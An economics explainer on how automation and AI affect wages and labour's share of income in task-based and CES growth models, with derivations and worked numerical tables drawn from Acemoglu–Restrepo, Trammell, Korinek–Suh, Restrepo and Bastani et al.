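This is a Cobb-Douglas function in K and L, with capital's exponent equal to I, the fraction of tasks that machines do. The wage is therefore (1−I) Y/L, and labour's share is 1−I. More capital still leaves income shares unchanged, but automation raises I and so reduces labour's share.

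Hernando Zuleta (2008) and Pietro Peretto and John Seater (2013) had already published growth models in which technology changes the exponents directly. The task model gives a reason for the change, and *Tasks at Work*, a survey of the approach by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2026), includes the derivation.

In the formula Y = A K^α L^(1−α), automation changes A as well as α, because A contains the terms I^(−I) and (1−I)^(−(1−I)). A modeller who raises α by hand can easily leave A unchanged and so omit part of the productivity gain. For example, with A = 1 and one unit each of capital and labour, output would stay at 1 for any α, so automation would appear to redistribute income without raising output.

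### The same automation with scarce and abundant capital

Suppose that every machine and every worker produces one unit in any task it can do, and that L = 1. Then B is 1 and the wage simplifies to

w = [K(1−I)/I]^I

Now let machines learn to do some additional tasks, so that I rises from 1/3 to 0.4. The outcome depends on how much capital the economy has:

| K | I | Output Y | Wage w | Rental rate R | Labour share |
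|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.89 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.96 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 60% |
| 10 | 1/3 | 4.07 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.92 | 2.95 | 0.20 | 60% |

With one unit of capital, output rises by 3.7% and the wage falls by 6.7%. With ten units, both rise, output by 21% and the wage by 8.8%.

In both cases the *displacement effect* reduces labour's share by a tenth, from 67% to 60%. Workers who did the newly automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which raises the number of people per task by 11% and lowers the value of an additional worker. The *productivity effect* is the rise in output, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Multiplying the two effects gives the change in the wage, which falls by 6.7% when capital is scarce (0.9 × 1.037 = 0.933) and rises by 8.8% when it is abundant (0.9 × 1.209 = 1.088).

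The wage equals the marginal product of labour in every row. In the row where pay fell, the marginal product also fell, even though output rose.

### When automation raises the wage

The productivity effect is larger when capital is abundant because machines are then cheap relative to people. Moving a task to a machine saves the difference between the two costs. Differentiating the output formula shows that, in this example, the gain from automating slightly more is

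d ln Y / dI = ln(w/R)

The wage is (1−I)Y/L, so its growth is the growth of output minus 1/(1−I), which is the displacement effect. The wage therefore rises if

ln(w/R) > 1/(1−I)

When machines do a third of the tasks, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the wage must be at least 4.5 times the rental rate for automation to raise it. The wage is twice the rental rate with one unit of capital and twenty times the rental rate with ten, so automation raises the wage only in the second case. If workers and machines differ in productivity, the condition compares their costs of doing the marginal task, with w/γ(I) replacing w and R/η(I) replacing R.

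Firms automate as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper than the worker, before the saving reaches that size, so there is a wide range in which automation is profitable and lowers the wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies in this range "so-so". The wage falls most when a machine only just undercuts the worker it replaces, because output barely changes. At I = 1/3, moving one more percent of all tasks to such machines lowers the wage by about 1.5%. A machine that does the work for a tenth of the cost displaces the same number of people but raises everyone's wage.

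The cost saving needed for further automation to raise the wage grows quickly as people are left with fewer tasks. Human labour must cost 7.4 times as much as the machine when half of all tasks are automated, and 148 times as much when 80% are. In the economy with ten units of capital, the wage rises until machines do about 54% of tasks, where it peaks at 3.18. If automation continues to 80% with no new capital, output reaches 10.4, more than double its starting level, but the wage falls to 2.08, below the initial 2.71.

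Acemoglu and Restrepo consider a fall in the wage realistic. In their example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.7, workers and machines are equally productive in every task, and automation lowers the wage whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output. The lower limit implies that 40% of tasks are automated, and applying their formulas with that share gives an upper limit of about 4.6 instead of 6.5. The US capital stock is worth roughly three years of output, which is within both ranges, so a fall is plausible. However, the example assumes equal productivity and does not estimate it for any actual technology.

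### What can push the wage back up

The table holds the capital stock fixed, but automation also raises the return on capital. With K = 1, the rental rate rises by 24%, which gives people a reason to build more machines. If the capital stock then grows by 19%, the wage returns to 1.26. If savers keep adding capital until the rental rate falls back to its old level of 0.63, the capital stock ends up 44% larger than before automation, output 20% higher and the wage 8% higher, at 1.36. Labour's share remains at 60%.

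Restrepo states the general version of this result, which goes back to Herbert Simon in 1965. In a competitive economy with constant returns, if investors will supply any amount of capital at an unchanged cost, a technology that lowers production costs must raise the average wage. The savings go to workers because the owners of capital earn the same return as before. The average wage can therefore fall only if capital is temporarily scarce or permanently more expensive, so the speed at which investment responds is one of the more important assumptions in a simulation of automation.

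Automation can raise the average wage while lowering some workers' wages. Restrepo's model has several groups of workers with different skills, and automation mainly displaces the groups whose tasks it takes over. If they can move to other work for slightly lower pay, their competition spreads the loss across all workers, and with elastic capital every wage rises. If they cannot, and the new machines save little money, their wages can fall while others' rise. A simulation with one type of labour and one wage cannot represent this difference.

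Machines can also get better at tasks they already do, as when a factory replaces its conveyor belts with faster ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation. It raises η(i) for tasks below I but leaves I unchanged, so it displaces no workers and has the same effect as the better capital described at the start of this section. With 40% of tasks automated, doubling the machines' productivity in those tasks raises both output and the wage by 32%.

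Finally, people may acquire new tasks. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new task enters at the top of the range, where labour has an advantage, and an old automated task drops out at the bottom. Labour's share rises because machines now do a smaller fraction of the tasks. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over existing ones, the share stays constant and wages grow with output. The constant share in Cobb-Douglas models would then result from two opposing changes that happened to balance, and may not continue to.

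However, a firm will replace an old automated task with a new human one only if the new task is cheaper per unit. The worker's productivity advantage over the old machine must therefore exceed w/R, the ratio of the wage to the rental rate of capital. In the economy with ten units of capital and 40% automation, that ratio is 15. The cheaper machines are relative to labour, the more productive workers must be in new tasks to hold labour's share steady.

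### How labour's share can fall when σ is below 1

If σ is below 1 and automation amounts to better and more plentiful capital, it should have increased labour's share, but that share has fallen in many countries. Del Río and Rebelo still treat technology as changing the efficiency of capital and labour, and they conclude from the data that capital has become less efficient in most of the 29 countries. By their calculation, the growth of capital per worker raised labour's share by about 0.28% a year on average, and changes in the relative efficiency of labour and capital lowered it by about 0.33%. A long decline in the efficiency of capital is hard to reconcile with the improvement in computers over the same decades, though the aggregate also includes buildings and much else.

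In the task model, automation increases the weight of capital in production and reduces that of labour. Restrepo shows that this lowers labour's share in a single firm or industry, whether the elasticity of substitution σ is above or below 1. σ measures how firms respond to changes in the prices of machines and workers, not which tasks a new invention will allow machines to do. In Restrepo's richer model, the direction of the effects on the whole economy is harder to determine, because automation also changes wages and moves business between firms and industries.

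Thomas Piketty blamed the growth of capital for labour's falling share of income, an explanation that requires σ to be above 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that automation may have caused both the growth of capital and the fall in labour's share. In their account, automation reduced labour's share and raised the return on capital, which led to more investment. With σ below 1, that investment softened the fall.

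### Automation that leaves the exponents alone

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries, and for much of that time labour's share of income was fairly stable. One explanation is that new tasks were created for workers. *Understanding Growth Through Automation* (Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares, 2022) offers another that does not require new tasks. In its model, automation can continue indefinitely while output follows a Cobb-Douglas function whose exponents stay constant.

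A firm in this model must complete a fixed list of tasks to make one unit of output, and doing more of one task cannot make up for omitting another. Each task takes either one unit of labour or k(q) units of capital, where q ranks tasks from easiest to hardest to automate. Firms automate every task for which R k(q) is less than w, up to a cutoff q*. They substitute between capital and labour only by moving this cutoff.

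Suppose that the number of tasks ranked above q is 1/(Aq) and that the capital requirement rises with the cube of q, as k(q) = 2q³/Z, where Z measures the quality of machines. Adding up the tasks on each side of the cutoff gives the labour and capital needed per unit of output:

L/Y = 1/(A q*)  and  K/Y = q*²/(A Z)

Eliminating q* leaves Y = A (ZK)^(1/3) L^(2/3). If machines become twice as productive at every task, firms automate more tasks, and labour per unit of output falls by 21%. The wage rises by 26%, and labour's share remains two thirds.

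The wage rises here because machines improve at all tasks, including those they were already doing. The improvement therefore displaces workers from some tasks and deepens automation in those already automated, and with these particular functions the two effects on labour's share cancel exactly. Acemoglu and Restrepo's experiment instead extends the range of automation without improving the existing machines. When Drozd and colleagues confine progress to the tasks that firms were just about to automate, they also find that labour's share must fall, because automating such tasks saves almost nothing. Labour's share also falls if machines suddenly become cheap at scattered tasks further up the ranking.

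Cobb-Douglas requires this pattern of tasks, though the tasks can be numbered differently. If the capital requirement is instead e^q − 1, another pattern the paper tries, improving all machines equally raises labour's share. Drozd and colleagues defend their pattern by noting that it is a power law, a type of distribution that many simple random processes generate. They sketch one such process, in which new tasks keep arriving at random while machines improve at a steady rate, but they do not claim to show that real tasks follow it. Their argument that progress is evenly spread applies to the long run, over which tasks go in and out of use and the benefits of each invention have time to diffuse.

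The paper shows that counting the jobs machines have taken over is not enough to tell whether α has changed. A modeller also needs to know how much the same technology improved the work machines were already doing. Drozd and colleagues think that information technology breaks the historical pattern. Adding a chip and some software to a machine costs roughly the same whatever the task, so it saves the most on complicated tasks that would otherwise have needed elaborate equipment. This bias towards harder tasks lowers labour's share.

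AI may well make machines better at the tasks they already do and also enable them to take on new ones. In *Data-Driven Automation*, both effects come from the data that firms collect while producing. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so that automation eventually reaches nearly all of them, the wage rises at first and then levels off while output keeps growing.

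## What is a worker paid when machines can do the same work?

In the task model, some tasks always remain that only people can do, and the scarcity of workers for those tasks supports their wage. Models of more capable AI relax this assumption. In them, AI can do the same kinds of work as people throughout the economy, so it enters the production function as part of the labour input, alongside human labour. Competitive firms still pay workers their marginal product, but that now depends on how closely AI substitutes for a person and how much capital the AI requires.

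### AI inside the labour input

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses the function

Y = K^α [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

where H is human labour, a is the stock of AI capital and φ is its productivity. The square bracket combines human and AI work into one quantity of labour services, M = [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^(1/ρ). Output is then K^α M^(1−α), which is Cobb-Douglas with M in place of L. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. It can be quite different from the elasticity between labour and capital as a whole.

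Differentiating with respect to H gives the wage as a product of two parts:

w = (1−α)(K/M)^α × (M/H)^(1/σ)

The part before the multiplication sign is the value of one more unit of labour services. More AI raises M, which leaves less equipment for each unit, so this value falls by α percent for every 1% rise in M. The part after the sign is the amount of labour services that another hour of human work adds. It rises by 1/σ percent for the same 1% rise in M, because human work has become scarcer relative to AI work. The wage therefore rises if 1/σ is greater than α. This means σ must be below 1/α, which is about 3 when α is 0.33.

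Labour's share of income starts to fall at a much lower σ. A 1% rise in M raises output by 1−α percent and the wage by 1/σ − α percent, so the wage lags behind output whenever σ exceeds 1. If σ is between 1 and 3, more AI raises workers' pay but reduces their share of income. Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman, who also combine people and AI inside the labour input, find the same wage threshold of 1/α in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*.

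Yango sets σ to 2 and calculates what happens if AI capital grows by 10% while K and H stay the same. AI initially accounts for 20.6% of the value of labour services, so M grows by about 2.06%. The other rows keep that starting point and vary σ:

| σ between people and AI | Output | Wage | Labour's share (% of its old level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.38% | +3.44% | +2.06% |
| 1 | +1.38% | +1.38% | 0 |
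| 2 (Yango's value) | +1.38% | +0.35% | −1.03% |
| 3.03 | +1.38% | 0 | −1.38% |
| 5 | +1.38% | −0.27% | −1.65% |
| Perfect substitutes | +1.38% | −0.68% | −2.06% |

Firms in Yango's model charge about 11% more than their costs, so the wage is 90% of the marginal product. A constant markup lowers every wage by the same proportion and does not change the thresholds. The 53% labour share that Yango reports is a share of costs. With the markup, labour's share of output is about 48%.

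Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible, because most estimates of substitution between labour and capital lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and even the high ones reach only about 1.3. Aum and Shin's estimate for software, 1.6, is also well below 3. But these estimates describe machines and programs that mostly need people to operate them, so they are weak evidence about an AI that can do a person's entire job. Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce.

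The negative entries in the wage column also depend on a fixed K. If investors add equipment until K/M returns to its old level, the value of a unit of labour services does not change. More AI then raises the wage at any finite σ, and leaves it unchanged if AI is a perfect substitute. In Yango's full simulation, however, savers move money out of physical capital and into AI. An improvement in AI raises output by about 0.11% at first and the wage by only 0.027%.

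### When a machine can do the whole job

If AI and people are perfect substitutes, their work simply adds up. Philip Trammell, an economist, analysed this case in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Firms divide their capital between equipment, which makes labour more productive, and robots, which do the labour. Let E be the amount used as equipment, and suppose that c units of capital can do one worker's job. The remaining K − E units then do the work of (K−E)/c people, and output is

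Y = E^α [L + (K−E)/c]^(1−α)

Write N for the quantity in the square bracket, which counts workers and their robot equivalents together. The wage follows in three steps.

1. Another unit of equipment adds αY/E to output.
2. Another worker adds (1−α)Y/N. A unit of capital used as a robot does 1/c of a worker's job, so it adds (1−α)Y/(cN).
3. Firms shift capital between the two uses until both add the same amount, which is the rental rate R. A worker adds c times as much as a unit of robot capital, so

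w = cR

A worker earns what it costs to rent the capital that would do the same job. At a higher wage, firms would replace people with robots, and at a lower wage they would replace robots with people.

Setting the two marginal products of capital equal also gives E = α(K + cL). Substituting this into the production function yields

Y = α^α (1−α)^(1−α) c^(α−1) (K + cL)

Output is now linear in K + cL, where each worker counts as c units of capital. The marginal product of labour is α^α (1−α)^(1−α) c^α. This does not depend on K or L, so accumulating more capital does not raise the wage while firms are using robots.

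The familiar economy with α = 1/3, K = 8 and L = 1 shows how large the change can be:

| K | c | Output Y | Wage w | Rental rate R | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no robots | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.08 | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 80 | 2 | 27.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 1 | 4.76 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 11% |

When c is 2, firms keep 3.33 units of capital as equipment and turn 4.67 into robots, which do the work of 2.33 people. Output rises by two thirds, and the wage halves to 0.67. The wage still equals the marginal product of labour, since 1% more human labour would raise output from 3.333 to 3.340, or 0.67 per unit of labour added.

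At the old rental rate of 0.083, a robot would have cost 0.167, an eighth of the worker's wage. The wage does not fall that far because every firm wants robots at that price, and their demand for capital quadruples the rental rate. By the same reasoning, Trammell argues that the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity will rise if it can do a day's valuable work. This is a reply to the common worry that nobody will hire a person at a decent wage if a robot can do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour.

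Under the saving rule used earlier (people save 25% of income and 5% of capital wears out each period), the capital stock settled at 11.2 without robots, because each extra machine earned less than the one before. With robots, the return on capital stays at 0.33 however much capital there is, so the stock never stops growing. After 50 periods, output is 21.3 and labour's share is 3.1%, but the wage is still 0.67. The wage equals the marginal product of labour in every period, even though labour's share falls and wages stop rising with productivity.

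However, firms use robots only if the wage would otherwise exceed cR. With 8 units of capital, that requires c to be below 16. If each robot takes 54 units of capital (c = 54), firms build none and the wage stays at 1.33. If the economy accumulates more capital, the wage rises until the stock reaches 27, then stops at 2.00. Robots that can do everything a worker does therefore cap the wage, but if they are expensive, the cap can be higher than what workers earn today.

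Other models also tie the wage to the cost of a machine, but only under certain conditions. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI during the transition, when firms use both. If AI later becomes cheaper than these workers, they all move to producing AI, where they earn their marginal product. In *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor* (Mookherjee and Ray, 2020), robots replace people more effectively in some sectors than in others, and the two work side by side only in sectors where they cost the same for the same work.

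Falling wages also reduce the incentive to automate, but this may not help workers much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that firms lose interest in further automation as the wage approaches the cost of AI, by which time the people who still have jobs earn little more than it would cost to replace them.

### What can move the wage afterwards

Suppose that equipment improves, so that each unit does the work of q old ones, while robots stay the same. With α at 1/3, the wage becomes

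w = 0.53 (qc)^(1/3)

Doubling the quality of equipment raises the wage by 26%. Halving the capital needed for a robot lowers it by 21%. If both happen, the wage in the example stays at 0.67, although output rises by 80%, from 3.33 to 6. For the wage to return to 1.33, equipment would have to become eight times as good with no improvement in robots. Economic theory does not determine whether equipment or robots will improve faster.

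Wages can also keep growing if people and machines are slightly complementary. Under the square-root function from the first section, Y = (√K + √L)², machines can produce output with no workers at all, but more capital still raises the wage because people and machines are not perfect substitutes. Trammell concludes that with constant returns to scale and only one kind of capital, full automation of this sort raises wages even as labour's share shrinks.

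Trammell thinks economists who stop there overlook that capital has different uses. Suppose some firms produce with capital alone and others combine capital with workers in a Cobb-Douglas function. If each unit of capital produces 1/12 of a unit of output on its own, which is what it already earns alongside workers when K is 8, nothing changes. If it produces 1/3, seven of the eight units of capital move to the firms without workers. The workers keep their jobs but have only one unit of capital left to work with, and the wage falls to 0.67.

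Output is 3.33, as in the robot example. In both cases capital can earn 0.33 per unit in a new use, so anyone who wants to equip a worker must match that price. This reduces the worker's pay even if no machine takes over the worker's job.

Technology that makes workers more productive can offset this. With α at 1/3, the wage stays constant if labour's productivity grows half as fast as the productivity of capital working alone. According to Trammell's post, the wage rises if the two grow at the same rate. This is true in this example, but only because α is below 1/2.

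The fixed supply of land and minerals puts downward pressure on wages as the number of robots grows. Suppose that land receives a tenth of all income, so that output is the earlier robot economy's output raised to the power 0.9. Increasing the capital stock from 8 to 80 then lowers the wage from 0.53 to 0.43, because more robots share the same land. Trammell thinks this effect is weak now because natural resources account for a small share of income, and he regards constant returns as a reasonable approximation for economies not too different from today's. The approximation might fail in an economy with hundreds of times as many robots as people.

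Mookherjee and Ray show that labour's share can approach zero without new inventions or falling robot quality requirements. People can accumulate any number of machines but not copies of themselves, so growth makes labour scarce and gives firms a reason to automate. Making robots also takes workers, so high wages might keep robots expensive. But once robots can do enough of that work, their price follows the price of capital instead.

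Wages in Mookherjee and Ray's model can fall, stay constant or rise without limit. They can keep rising if there is always another sector in which robots are poor replacements for people, because firms automate such a sector only after wages have risen enough to justify the expense. Labour could also keep a positive share of income if richer households spent more and more of their income on products of those sectors, or if technical progress favoured human workers.

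### Wages can collapse before machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, return to the task model and ask how it behaves as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human task, comes closer. They assume that one unit of capital does as much as one worker in any task that machines can do, and that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for another. They find that labour loses its scarcity once the automated task share reaches

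I = K/(K+L)

At this threshold, the capital in each automated task, K/I, equals the number of workers in each human task, L/(1−I). An extra worker in a human task adds no more output than an extra machine in an automated one. If automation goes further, some people do tasks that machines could do, and the wage stays equal to the rental rate.

With 8 units of capital per worker, the threshold is 89%. With 10 units it is 91%, which is also the threshold for the economy in the previous section. The wage there peaked at 3.18 when machines did 54% of tasks. By the time machines do 91%, it has fallen to 1, the same as the rental rate, although only people do the other 9%. How easily tasks substitute for one another doesn't change the threshold, but it does change how wages move before reaching it. In an example with 10 units of capital and tasks that are very hard to substitute, Korinek and Suh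 find that wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, begin to fall at around 83%, and lose about 85% of their value by the threshold.

More capital raises the threshold, so what happens to wages depends on how fast automation advances relative to saving. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. At the start, machines perform 61% of tasks and labour receives 66% of income.

- In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely.
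- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, while output growth heads for 18% a year.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long list of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make people scarce again.

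With these settings, the wage collapses from about 1.40 to 0.50, a fall of 64%. The fourth scenario matters for interpreting simulations because pay collapses and growth fully returns without any change in how firms set wages.

Korinek and Suh derive long-run limits on how fast automation can proceed without wages collapsing. With their parameter values, the limits are 9% and 18% of remaining human tasks per year. Up to 9%, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, saving cannot keep up, so faster automation slows wage growth. Wages keep rising in this range, but labour's share goes to zero. The working paper states that the share goes to one, which contradicts its own growth rates. Above 18%, the wage falls to the rental rate and stays there. The limits are this high because the model assumes that, once machines can do everything, each unit of capital produces half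 a unit of output a year.

Wages do much worse when the model includes a scarce resource such as minerals. If that resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the rental rate after 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario. No amount of saving prevents this, because the scarce resource eventually makes further investment unprofitable. Korinek and Suh also find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could keep labour scarce and wages growing.

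*Data-Driven Automation* finds another way for wages to keep growing. If tasks substitute easily for one another, firms may leave some of them unautomated, and in that case better machines keep raising the wage. Korinek and Suh rule this out by assuming that tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

Trammell objects to a separate calculation by Korinek and Suh, which finds a low wage under perfect substitution. They fitted a CES function to today's economy and then raised the elasticity of substitution without limit, while holding the function's other parameter fixed. Trammell argues that holding a different combination of parameters fixed would be just as reasonable and could give any answer, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. The robot example has the same problem, because the wage after full automation depends on c, and economists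 cannot estimate c from data on an economy without such robots.

### When computing power can replace every skill

In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, the equivalent machine is a quantity of computing power, or compute. AGI means that every kind of work has some finite compute cost, including physical work and work such as therapy, where a computer may need a great deal of compute to make up for the missing human touch. As compute grows without limit, the wage approaches

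w = (output from one more unit of compute) × (compute needed to do the worker's job)

which is w = cR again. People specialise in whatever task would take the most compute to replace, since that is where they save the most.

Firms may never automate some jobs. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at the same level while everything else expands. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and live performance might be supplementary. Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, at least in part. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human, but it pays less than the cost of replacing the worker with compute, because otherwise firms would automate it.

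Since the wage has a ceiling and output does not, labour's share approaches zero. Restrepo illustrates this with estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the economy's computing capacity could one day reach 10^54. Restrepo puts current capacity at 10^21, which suggests that the limit is far off, since eight billion brains come to about 10^26 at the low estimate. Software that did human work with much less computation than a brain uses would bring the limit closer and lower the wage relative to the price of compute.

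Restrepo nevertheless shows that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. Restrepo considers a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the population, who move to a zone without AGI and produce as people did before. With constant returns to scale, the group's output equals its old wages. The rest of the economy loses the group's current wages, since workers earn their marginal product. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so the group's current wages must be at least as high as its old ones.

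This result differs from the example in which robots halved the wage because Restrepo's economy before AGI has no capital, so workers receive all output. In the example, workers moving to a robot-free zone would need 8 units of equipment to produce as before, and would now pay 0.33 per unit instead of 0.083. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone has to compete for them, but expects AGI to help expand their supply. If capital can grow until its return falls back to normal, as in Simon's result from the previous section, the workers' disadvantage disappears.

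The path to this limit can be smooth or abrupt. If compute is the bottleneck, firms automate each task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Total wages then rise steadily, though pay in a particular occupation may fall temporarily. If inventing the software is the bottleneck, compute is already plentiful when an invention arrives, so firms adopt it at once. Workers' pay drops suddenly when the software takes over the last of their tasks that only people could do, because they lose the premium they earned for that skill.

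### Fewer jobs, with steady pay in those that remain

As labour's share of income approaches zero, total labour income can either grow or shrink towards zero. In Edhan and Hellman's model, this income near full automation is proportional to the fraction of tasks that still need people, multiplied by terms for how much AI helps people with those tasks and for the amounts of other inputs. If that fraction falls faster than the other terms grow, total labour income goes to zero.

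Edhan and Hellman then extend this to jobs, each of which combines several core tasks and needs a person until machines can do all of them. Suppose that every job has five core tasks, spread at random over the range of tasks. When machines can do 90% of tasks, 41% of jobs still need a person. At 99% the figure is 4.9%, and at 99.9% it is 0.5%. If the other terms stay constant, the number of jobs and total labour income both fall by about nine tenths between 99% and 99.9%, while average pay per surviving job falls by only about 2%. If AI makes the remaining workers productive enough, average pay per job can rise without limit while total labour income falls towards zero.

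This average is total labour income divided by the number of jobs that still need a person. The wage, by contrast, is the marginal product of an hour of human labour, because the model assumes competitive pay. If as many people as before want to work, nearly the same income per job is spread over about ten times as many hours, and hourly pay falls by about 90%. Average income per remaining job can therefore stay steady while the marginal product of labour approaches zero.

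## How far do wages in macro simulations depend on the modeller's assumptions?

In nearly all the automation models described so far, workers earn their marginal product, yet the predictions for wages range from unlimited growth to collapse. The wage rule alone therefore determines little of the forecast, which depends more on the modeller's other assumptions, above all how much capital the economy can add and at what price.

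Spencer Bastani and three co-authors wrote *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* to study whether AI will strain European budgets, so wages are a secondary concern. Their model combines Cobb-Douglas tasks, competitive pricing and 2023 data for the 27 EU countries. They solved it twice for the same wave of automation, once assuming that firms can rent any amount of capital at a fixed rate and once assuming that the capital stock cannot grow, so the wage results can be compared directly.

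### A wage formula with no workers in it

The economy has a market sector and a tax-funded sector that provides services such as health care and education. Workers move freely between them, so both pay the same wage, w. Each sector combines its tasks using the Cobb-Douglas function described earlier, and machines can do a fraction I of them. One machine produces A_K units of a task and one worker produces one unit, so a unit costs R/A_K with a machine and w with a worker.

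Every task has the same weight, so a unit of market output costs

(R/A_K)^I × w^(1−I)

Competition keeps this cost equal to the price of market output, which is 1. Solving for the wage gives

w = (A_K/R)^(I/(1−I))

where I is the automated share in the market sector. This is still the marginal product of labour. The number of workers does not appear because the formula takes the rental rate as given. If more people look for work, investors supply proportionally more machines, and the marginal product stays the same.

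Bastani and co-authors infer the automated share, I, from labour's share of income, which gives 0.539 in the market sector and 0.224 in public services. They also assume that using a machine initially saves 20% of a task's cost, so a task that costs 1.13 with a worker costs 0.90 with a machine. In their benchmark scenario, the automated share rises by 5 percentage points in the market sector and 2.5 in public services. Putting the market sector's new share, 0.589, into the formula raises the wage from 1.128 to 1.159, or by 2.8%. Automation in public services does not affect this figure, because with a fixed rental rate only the market sector's costs determine the wage.

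### The same wage rule with and without new capital

The 2.8% rise requires 23% more capital. If the capital stock stays at its old level, the same automation lowers the wage by 9.4%, or by 9.9% if governments also keep the quantity of public services constant. The first and last rows of this table are the two published cases. The middle rows come from solving the same equations for capital stocks between those two.

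| Growth of the capital stock | Rental rate | Saving from using a machine | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed stock) | 0.172 | 4% | −9.4% |
| 10% | 0.166 | 13% | −4.0% |
| 18% | 0.161 | 18% | 0 |
| 23% (fixed rental rate) | 0.158 | 22% | +2.8% |

Every row uses the same wage rule. When machines can do more tasks but nobody can build more machines, firms bid up the rental rate on existing ones until most of the cost saving is gone. That leaves almost no productivity effect to offset the displacement effect.

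With capital fixed, pay would fall even if machines saved much more than the 20% used here. Under the condition derived earlier for a single sector, automation raises the wage in an economy with the EU's labour share of 52% only if labour costs at least about seven times as much as a machine. With a 20% saving, labour costs 1.25 times as much, and a 30% saving would raise the ratio only to 1.43.

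Labour's share, by contrast, hardly depends on the capital assumption. It falls from 52% to about 47% in both published cases, because each sector's labour share is one minus its automated share. A modeller who gets labour's share right could therefore still be wrong about whether workers get richer.

The growth forecast also depends on the capital assumption. Real value added rises by 12.3% with a fixed rental rate and by 0.6% with a fixed capital stock. Capital earns about half of all income, so a 23% larger capital stock adds between 10 and 11% to output, while the savings on newly automated tasks add only about 1%. Most of the 12.3% therefore comes from investment that the model assumes. The figure is also gross of depreciation, because the model has no investment spending and counts as consumption the output that a real economy would use to replace worn-out machines.

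Bastani and co-authors suggest reading the fixed capital stock as the short run and the fixed rental rate as the long run, though they do not model the transition. The length of that transition matters a great deal to workers. If the automation happened all at once and the capital stock then grew 2% a year faster than it otherwise would have, the wage would stay below its old level for about eight years.

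The long-run case may also be too favourable. A small country can import capital without affecting its price, but the EU is large, and other economies would probably be automating at the same time. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* acknowledges that this could raise the world rental rate. In the table, an increase from 0.158 to 0.161, less than 2%, is enough to eliminate the wage gain.

Who owns the new capital doesn't affect the wage, but it affects how much a country gains overall. If foreign investors own all of it, residents gain only through their pay. Wages make up 52% of income, so a 2.8% wage rise increases residents' income by about 1.4%, while value added rises by 12%.

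### Why larger shocks have no solution with fixed capital

Bastani and co-authors also consider a 10-point rise in the market sector's automated share. With a fixed rental rate, this works as before. The wage formula requires machines to remain cheaper than workers, and with a fixed capital stock they find no solution that meets this condition.

Korinek and Suh's threshold, described in the previous section, explains the problem. At the calibrated productivity, the EU's capital stock can do the work of 1.16 people for every person in work, so labour stops being scarce when machines can do 1.16/2.16, or 54%, of tasks. The benchmark shock raises the automated share of the whole economy from 48% to about 53%, just short of the threshold. A 10-point shock in the market sector would raise it to 56–58%. Firms would then want more machines than exist even once machines were no cheaper than workers,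 so they would leave some of the automatable tasks to people.

The paper does not report the wage in that case, but it follows from the cost formula. If a worker and a machine cost the same, every task costs w, and so does a unit of output. Competition makes that cost equal to 1, so the wage falls from 1.128 to 1, a drop of 11.3%. Further automation does not lower the wage until the capital stock changes.

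Solving the original equations for the 10-point shock without checking which input is cheaper wrongly gives a fall in the wage of about 19%. In that solution, firms rent machines that cost more than the workers they replace. The wage still equals a derivative of the production function, but no competitive firm would choose to produce this way.

### How the data and the type of AI change the forecast

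The EU model measures automation through labour's share of income, so oddities in the accounts end up in the wage forecast. For a small change with a fixed rental rate,

growth of w = ln(A_K w/R) × (rise in I) / (1−I)

The wage gain is larger where labour's measured share, 1−I, is smaller. With the same 5-point shock and 20% saving, the exact formula, w = (A_K/R)^(I/(1−I)), gives a wage increase of 2.4% in Germany, 4.0% in Greece and 6.4% in Ireland.

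These differences do not reflect what machines can do in each country. Ireland's market sector appears to pay only 23% of its value added to employees, partly because multinational companies book profits there. Greece has many self-employed people, whose income Bastani and co-authors count as capital income. When they count two thirds of it as labour income instead, Greece drops from second to twenty-third of the 27 countries ranked by how much automation worsens the government budget.

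The wage also depends on which workers the modeller assumes AI will make more productive. In the same model, a technology that makes market-sector workers 5% more productive, without taking over any of their tasks, raises the wage by 5%. If it instead makes teachers and doctors 5% more productive, public services become cheaper but the wage does not change, because it is still determined by the market sector. Two modellers who agree on the size of the productivity gain from AI could therefore predict different wages if they assign the gain to different workers.

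### Setting aside a rent for the owners of AI

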